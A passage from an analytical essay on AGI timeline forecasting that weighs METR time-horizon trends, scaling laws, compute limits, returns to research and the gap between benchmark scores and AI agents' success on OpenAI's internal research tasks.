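The formula corresponds to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a trend of age a lasts to a total age x is (a/x)^α, with the exponent α equal to 1. Alexander admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI, and the estimate depends on α. When α is 1, the median remaining life is seven years but the mean is infinite, because a few trends last very long. If "about as long again" refers to the mean, α has to be 2, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

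The start date matters even more:

| Start of the trend | Age in mid-2026 | Ends within two years, α = 1 | Ends within two years, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began to win at image recognition | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, the usual start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, when progress sped up | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

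Alexander states Lindy's law in terms of the time since a trend last changed shape. If the speed-up of 2024 was a real change, the last row applies, and the 22% becomes 50%. The start date should also match the forecast, so anyone who extends the 3.6-month doubling time should count from 2024. METR's November figures put a month-long horizon about ten months away. The chance that the trend breaks before then is about 10% if it began in 2019 and about 25% if it began in mid-2024. Lindy's law also doesn't specify whether a break would speed the trend up or slow it down, and the last one sped it up.

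The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People began to study this trend because it had become dramatic, and a logistic curve gains the most hours per month at its midpoint. If fast growth is what attracts attention, observers are more likely to be near the midpoint than they would be if they had arrived at random. Knowledge of the process can also override the formula. For example, the formula gives an 80-year-old an even chance of living to 160. A trend that depends on ever-larger spending may be like the 80-year-old, because its age suggests that it is running out of room to grow.

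Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than relying on Lindy's law, and challenges sceptics to present a model or accept the default. This challenge seems fair, but it also applies to forecasters who extend the line for decades, since by Alexander's own figures the trend has only an even chance of lasting until 2033.

### Was the speed-up of 2024 temporary?

The recent speedup may be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers began using it heavily to train reasoning models in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculates that time horizons had grown about tenfold a year since then, up from about threefold before, and predicts a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027.

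Reinforcement learning began as a small share of the computing power used in training. If it takes 1%, a developer can use ten times as much and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, using ten times as much would multiply the total by 5.5. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole computing budget.

Even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect on dates. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven leaves horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise be, and a later slowdown doesn't undo that gain. This is why the essay's author expected a slowdown but still had a median forecast for AGI of only three years.

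Epoch AI's results fit this explanation. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on the coding test WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Models also began using more computing power per answer in the same months that the new training was introduced, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

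By November 2026 the predicted slowdown had not appeared on METR's tasks, where the doubling time was still about 3.6 months. But METR had changed the tasks again, and its January revision had itself made the trend steeper. Readers of the essay had noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to return to its old slope after OpenAI's o3 model of April 2025, but that pattern didn't last. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, more than three times that of Opus 4.6.

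Evidence from real work is mixed. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded at 23% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours in October. They did better on tasks twice as long, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, faster than METR's old trend. The mix of tasks may have changed, though. Naam also finds that the task length the agents could handle with 80% success on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply.

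On balance, the faster rate seems to have lasted longer than a brief gain from reinforcement learning would have. AI's growing role in research may have sustained the faster rate as the first gains ran out. If so, a forecast for 2027 should depend more on that role than on the history of reinforcement learning.

### The choice of axis

All these arguments about the shape of the trend depend on the vertical axis, where equal intervals may not represent equal differences in capability. If scores only rank models, any scale that preserves their order is equally legitimate, even one that turns an exponential into a plateau.

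METR's own formula provides an example. Suppose the horizon grows exponentially. The chance of success on tasks of a fixed length L is then:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β)

Plotted against time, the success rate on tasks of a fixed length follows a logistic curve. With METR's November doubling time and a slope β of 0.6, a developer whose best model succeeds at half of 27-hour tasks would have one that succeeds at 80% a year later and 94% the year after. The gain shrinks from 30 percentage points to 14, although the horizon grows tenfold in each year. Progress could therefore be correctly described as exponential, judging by the horizon, or as reaching a plateau, judging by the success rate.

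Plotting the horizon in hours on a linear axis also has odd consequences. It implies that AI made more than four times as much progress in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 as in its entire history up to GPT-5. On a logarithmic axis, the same step is about two and a half doublings, half as many as between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Defining the time horizon differently can also change how fast it grows. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. On METR's data, that horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual horizon over the same period.

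The objection affects claims about inflection points more than claims about ceilings, because an inflection point depends on the axis. The logistic curve in the Wharton paper has one in June 2025 when the axis is in hours, but on METR's logarithmic axis the same curve bends downwards from the start and has none. A level that no model ever passes remains a ceiling on any scale. Later models could therefore refute the paper's low ceiling, but there is no such test for whether growth is "really" exponential.

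Predictions of when AI will reach a given capability are more open to error than predictions of how far it can progress. A forecaster who extends a straight line on METR's logarithmic axis assumes that each future doubling will take as long as recent ones, even though Nguyen and Fithian found that past doublings were not equally hard.

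## Forecasting from computing power and research effort

Some forecasters try to supply the kind of facts that Norton's standard requires. They estimate how fast the main inputs to AI progress will grow, namely computing power and research into better ways to use it. They then estimate what that growth will achieve, which takes more assumptions than extending a trend line.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, estimate three growth rates. Computing power per dollar has risen by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and spending on AI hardware by about 2.5 a year for the last ten years. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a fixed level of performance to about a third each year. Multiplying the three gives the growth in "effective compute":

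1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 times a year

They round this down to ten. The factor of three for algorithms is among the less certain, and one recent estimate is six, which would double the total.

### What a scaling law predicts

Developers begin building a language model by training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. This stage is pretraining. The model's error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a scaling law for this loss:

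L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra error from using a finite model and finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

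With these exponents, halving the second term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much data. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much computation. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is above the floor. Using 90 times the computation would lower the loss to 1.81.

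According to Genewein and colleagues, such laws have been highly predictive over limited ranges, although simple versions sometimes break down. The laws support the continuation premise by connecting progress to inputs that companies can plan and buy. But the formula doesn't include abilities, so a forecaster can use it to estimate that the loss will fall from 1.94 to 1.81 without knowing whether a model with a loss of 1.81 can run a research project.

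### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of their training. The third column below converts each loss L into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave the correct tokens (e^−L).

| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
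|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who wrote the essay, expects further transformative abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be. He also accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. The series therefore gives some reason to expect new abilities at lower losses, but we can't infer from it which loss, if any, amounts to AGI.

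The loss also doesn't reflect much of what has improved. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During that time, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast. Reasoning training greatly improved the models without lowering their pretraining loss, so a forecast based on the loss alone would have predicted almost no progress.

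Since GPT-5.3 the loss has fallen steeply. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but considers it possible because OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. The sample is also company code, so if newer models trained on more code that resembled it, their loss on it would fall faster than their loss on other text.

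The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also distort the series. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the series may not correct for this. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models and found that tokenizer differences can change perplexity by up to 21.6%. If the new tokenizer fits more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and there may have been more progress after GPT-4 than the flat stretch shows. The change can't explain the steep fall in 2026, which came long afterward.

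Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used OpenAI's sample and the same tokenizer, so the two losses are directly comparable. More results like this would help settle whether the curve reflects a general improvement or something specific to OpenAI's models.

### Biological anchors

To predict when AGI will arrive from trends in computing power, a forecaster needs to know how much computing power AGI would require. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy and now at METR, used biology to estimate the requirement for "transformative AI". This means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same as AGI.

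The first of the method's three steps is to estimate the computation needed to train such a system, using several "anchors". Cotra's lowest anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as a human brain performs by adulthood, about 10^24 operations (10^15 a second for roughly 10^9 seconds). The highest covers all the computation in nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave most weight to anchors in between, which combine the size of the brain with evidence on how much training artificial neural networks need.

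The second step is to project how much computation a developer could afford. Cotra assumed that hardware prices would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. The last step is to find the year when a developer could first afford the required computation, which is the forecast date. Averaging over the anchors gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved this date to about 2040.

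Together, the assumed rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year after 2025, far below the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate. If a system needs a million times more effective compute, reaching that level takes 15 years at the slower rate and six at the faster one. This difference in rates could explain much of the gap between Cotra's forecast of 2050 and the earlier dates forecast today, even if views about how hard AGI is have not changed.

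The anchors were the weaker part. The lowest and highest differ by 17 orders of magnitude, or more than 40 years at Cotra's rates, and no experiment could show which was closest to the truth. Researchers could also know how much computation the brain performs without knowing how to organise that computation. Later forecasters mostly used measurements of AI models instead of estimates based on the brain.

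### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a model that starts from METR's time horizons. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original version of the model used time horizons to set how much effective compute this milestone requires. A projection of effective compute then gives the date.

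In the second stage, AI automates "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning the most from them. Faster coding speeds up research only to a point, because researchers still have to decide what to try and then wait for computers to run it. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the third stage, AI researchers improve their successors, leading to top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would meet most definitions of AGI.

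Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown in development. Their individual estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

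The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). Because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, staff would have to become more than 1.7 times as productive to speed it up this much. For example, if progress grew with √(labour × computing power), labour would have to become 2.9 times as productive.

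They estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
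| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last date is earliest because the surviving runs usually start with higher research taste, about that of a median human researcher in September 2026, and because they include further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because few runs that satisfy both conditions grow as fast as those that satisfy only the first. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast AI's contribution grew over about six months, and there is little data on that growth.

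Discarding the runs that don't match new evidence is a sound way to update a model that is roughly right. But even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. A surprise that large is also evidence that something in the model is wrong, and if so, the few surviving runs may match the evidence for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model went wrong and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. The straight-line method seems easier to trust than the February median because it makes fewer assumptions about what happens next.

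The 1.7 figure is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If AI was responsible for the same share, its contribution could range from about 1.2 to 2.4. A contribution at the lower end would have been a much weaker reason to change the forecast.

The coding stage is also open to doubt. Naam argues that forecasts based on time horizons overestimate what AI can do in messy real work. OpenAI's figures for its own research show that automation is uneven. Its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of tasks that involved launching them and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A company would need high success rates on all three to do without its human engineers.

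Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains this caution by noting that past observations are noisy and that small changes in acceleration can move the dates a great deal.

### Limits on the inputs around 2030

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, argued in 2025 that computing power and the research workforce could not keep growing at their current rates much beyond 2030. He concluded that either AI would be able to speed up its own development by about then, or progress would probably slow a great deal.

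Money is the simplest of the limits. If spending on a training run grows by 2.5 times a year, the cost rises from $10 billion to about $1 trillion in five years. Only a few companies could pay the first amount, and it seems unlikely that any would pay the second unless AI were already earning enormous sums.

Epoch AI estimated the physical limits in August 2024. Its ranges for the largest training run possible by 2030 were wide:

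| Input | Amount available by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 gigawatts across linked US data centres | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million, counted as Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |

Considering all the limits together, Epoch judged that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible, and that power and chips were the most likely constraints. The computation used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, going from a run of 10^27 operations to one of 2 × 10^29 would take just under four years.

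GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes partly to a shortage of chips. A training run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total and also needed them to serve users and run experiments. The other reason was that there were cheaper ways to improve models, so a limit on one input doesn't necessarily stop progress.

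More recent evidence on supply is mixed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calculates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Part of that growth came from converting the existing video game chip industry to AI, which can't be repeated. Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing power may be rising, as it would if demand were growing faster than supply. Genewein and colleagues think that growth might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, and that models can work around a shortage of data by learning from their own practice. They consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its limits by then.

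These limits matter because a slowdown after 2030 would spread the later dates far apart. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030 and then only doubles each year. The date of AGI would depend on how much more effective compute it needs than models had at the end of 2026:

| Additional effective compute needed | Date if growth stays tenfold | Date if growth slows after 2030 |
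|---|---|---|
| 100 times | End of 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 10,000 times | End of 2030 | End of 2030 |
| 1 million times | End of 2032 | 2037 |
| 100 million times | End of 2034 | 2044 |

A forecaster who is equally unsure about all four rows would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and little chance of arriving in the few years after that. Todd's argument therefore implies that AGI will probably come either by then or much later. The argument's weak point is its assumption that research effort has to slow along with everything else. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, the research workforce could keep growing after companies run out of people to hire.

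### Diminishing returns to research

Automated research might not speed up indefinitely. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, continued only because the industry put vastly more people and money into research.

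Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, so the objection doesn't rule out AGI. It counts most against forecasts that depend on rapid acceleration, including the forecast that AI will go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI within months. As an example of accelerating growth that didn't last, Thorstad cites world population, which once grew so fast that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would become infinite in 2026.

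Modellers can accept that ideas get harder to find and still expect acceleration. Economists often describe research with an equation like this:

growth rate of S = k × R^λ / S^β

S is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. While humans do the research, R grows slowly and a positive β slows progress. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − β), and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

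The history of drugs and chips is evidence that β is positive, but it doesn't settle whether β is greater than λ. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in its partly redacted assessment of Anthropic, saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Pachocki says that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, so there may be easy ideas left for AI to find. Neither point shows that returns will hold up over a thousandfold improvement.

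A small difference between the two exponents has a large effect on dates. Suppose software efficiency now grows threefold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, and AGI needs a thousandfold improvement from software alone:

| λ − β | Change in growth rate with each tenfold gain | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Rises by 58% | 3.4 years |
| 0.1 | Rises by 26% | 4.5 years |
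| 0 | None | 6.3 years |
| −0.1 | Falls by 21% | 9.1 years |
| −0.2 | Falls by 37% | 13.6 years |

Lowering λ − β from 0.1 to −0.1 doubles the wait. At threefold growth a year, a tenfold gain takes about two years, so a forecaster would need roughly two years of data from largely automated research to tell these two cases apart. By then, nearly half the wait in the faster case would be over.

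## From test results to general ability

Forecasting when AGI will arrive requires more than correct predictions of every future score on METR's tasks. It also requires the bridge premise, which links test scores to general ability, and the threshold premise, which sets the level that counts as AGI. Doubts about the bridge premise go back to the early years of AI research.

### The first-step fallacy

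Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician, worked on machine translation in the 1950s and became one of its sharpest critics. His best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen", which can't be translated correctly without knowing that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. In 1960 he argued that translation programs lacked this kind of knowledge and that improving them in the same way would not supply it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that an early success is the first step on a path all the way to the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

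The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeated this criticism in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Mitchell argued that narrow intelligence may not lie on a continuum with general intelligence, so progress on narrow tasks may not be progress towards general intelligence, even though people had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards it. Mitchell considers common sense the obstacle that people keep failing to foresee.

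The later history of translation supports both sides. Language models now translate Bar-Hillel's sentence easily, so the obstacle was not permanent. But it lasted for about half a century, and the methods that overcame it drew little on the programs of the 1950s. Someone extrapolating from the progress of those programs would have been wrong about both when the obstacle would be overcome and how.

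Defenders of trend forecasts usually reply that today's systems are not narrow. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a single language model writes software, proves theorems and summarises contracts. Each new version also tends to improve at all of these. The Epoch Capabilities Index can combine many benchmarks into one number only because models that do well on one usually do well on the others.

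This is a good answer to the comparison with the monkey, but it covers only the tasks that somebody has tested. Scores on different tasks can also rise together because of a common cause. Children with bigger feet know more words, for example, because foot size and vocabulary both increase with age. Newer models have had more computing power and more training on every kind of task that developers care about, so their scores would rise together even if skill at one task did not help with another. Improvement on tasks that no developer had aimed at would be stronger evidence of general ability.

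Different abilities have also improved at different times. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 Second Thoughts essay on METR's first results, observes that someone plotting speech recognition scores in 2013 could have estimated the 2015 scores, but not foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. The essay compares this with manufacturing, where wind turbine prices fall more slowly than solar panel prices as production grows.

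### How a score can rise without the ability

In psychology, construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its users think it measures. A test can have good construct validity for people but poor validity for AI. Someone who passes a medical exam can usually also question a patient, because medical students learn to do both, but a model can learn one without the other. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, of which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data.

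The simplest way for a score to mislead is contamination, which happens when a model has seen a test's answers in training. Suppose a model can solve 30% of new problems but remembers the answers to a third of the test. Its score will be:

1/3 + (2/3 × 0.30) = 53%

Witkin points out that about 34% of METR's HCAST tasks have public solutions, although leaving out the published tasks changed most models' horizons only slightly. Without such a check, it is hard to know how much of a test score comes from memory.

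A developer can also train a model on the kinds of problem a test contains. The model then has a real skill, but a narrower one than the score suggests. *How to game the METR plot* explains how this could have worked with METR's original task set. By its count, only six tasks took people between two and four hours, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained a model on such contests could have raised its measured horizon without making it much better at other software work. METR has added long tasks since then, which makes this harder.

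The most serious problem is that nearly all benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can score. Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which includes automatic scoring and few penalties for mistakes. METR also rated the "messiness" of its original tasks on a scale from 0 to 16. According to Second Thoughts, the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar trends on its tidier and messier tasks, which is some evidence that messiness doesn't matter much, but none of its tasks were very messy.

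Developers also rely on automatic scoring in training, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can immediately check whether the model succeeded. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the ones where training is most effective, so even an uncontaminated benchmark will tend to overstate progress on other tasks. Epoch AI gives this as a reason the recent acceleration in its measures may not extend to work that is harder to check.

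### Work that is hard to score

METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, connects these results with the difficulty of applying reinforcement learning where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. The first result is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests designed by people the staff would have rejected. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so this is evidence that models lag on such tasks, not that they have stopped improving.

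A longer trial had a similar outcome. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which agents work on the same questions as an unpublished paper, so they can't find the answer online or in their training data. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the questions behind two AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing, and six days. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

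The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something else.

Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The Princeton team is also known for doubting rapid self-improvement, although it recruited some collaborators who disagreed, and it reported the disagreements. A reader of the essay noted that some of the failures, such as the unspent budget, could come from the software that ran the agents rather than the underlying models. Better software might fix those failures quickly.

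Work that is hard to score could slow the whole of research even if AI does the rest almost instantly. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of the work is easy to check and AI does that half 100 times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.98 times faster. This calculation assumes that people can't avoid the slow half, but fast experiments may sometimes substitute for good judgement about which ones to run.

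Easy scoring doesn't guarantee success either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people achieve a 1% speed-up for about $2,500 of labour, so the same $10,000 would have paid for about 4%. It's easy to measure whether a change helped, but volunteers had already improved the program dozens of times, so good ideas were presumably scarce. The current generation of models came out after the experiment and might do better.

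Models seem more useful on this kind of problem when a person works with them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

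### Success rates inside OpenAI

Records of how agents perform on a company's own work are less artificial than benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate doubled from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are averages, and success rates differ widely between kinds of work. The figures below come from OpenAI's own report, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

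| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Because of these differences, the average can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and code for running models, and the agents' success rates stay at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, average success rises from 36% to 52%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase. This is plausible because OpenAI's September report shows that technical help and monitoring,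 the two kinds of work at the top of the table, grew especially fast as uses of agents between January and August. The average could also understate improvement if researchers give agents harder tasks of the same length as the agents get better.

Other choices affect the level. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the remaining tasks were probably easier to check than average. Over the previous six months, a person had also intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as successes. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so a forecaster can't combine the two sets into one trend.

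Researchers still find the agents very useful. In an internal survey reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. They credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some pretraining staff said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had contributed to the key ideas. So agents that rarely succeed unaided can still have a large effect on research, and their low success rate may be a poor guide to how soon the human contribution will shrink.

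### The gap between benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company data to argue that benchmark-based forecasts are badly wrong. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert capability index scores into METR's time horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. The 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for tasks that fail because of vague instructions or broken tools.

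Part of the gap comes from the conversion. The longest 80% horizon that Naam gives from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, rather than 33 times. Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's staff were using in October, so the right factor is probably between 15 and 33.

Another part of the gap may come from whose working time the task lengths are based on. METR's times are for skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimated task lengths are for its own researchers, who know the code, a tenfold difference in speed could account for most of a 15-fold gap. It would reduce a 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold, which would still need another explanation.

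A fixed gap would delay a forecast without changing its shape. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's November rate. A growing gap would weaken the forecast much more, and Naam says the gap is growing. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The rates for two groups of tasks are enough to draw METR's S-shaped curve for each month, if typical tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively (the geometric midpoints).

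| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Over the same seven months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.8 times. The gap therefore widened by about half at 50% success and roughly tripled at 80%. The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those it is based on, and rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone could move each figure by about four minutes. Still, they agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October.

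The kind of work may explain the difference between the two rows. The curve became flatter between March and October, which means that success depended less on a task's length and more on something else. If agents fail at most tasks of a certain kind, even short ones, their average success can stay below 80% at almost every length while they get much better at long tasks of other kinds. On this reading, Naam is right that the 80% horizon has barely moved, but wrong to treat it as a measure of overall AI progress.

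The forecast date depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If the growth in the table continues, agents will be able to do a month of work (167 hours) by mid-2029 at 50% success and by about 2041 at 80%. METR's trend reaches the same length in September 2027. Seven months of data can't support forecasts that far ahead, and a change in the mix of tasks could have produced much of the growth or hidden some of it. But the comparison suggests that, when forecasting unaided work inside a company, a forecaster should add at least a year or two to a date taken directly from METR's trend.

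### What level would count as AGI?

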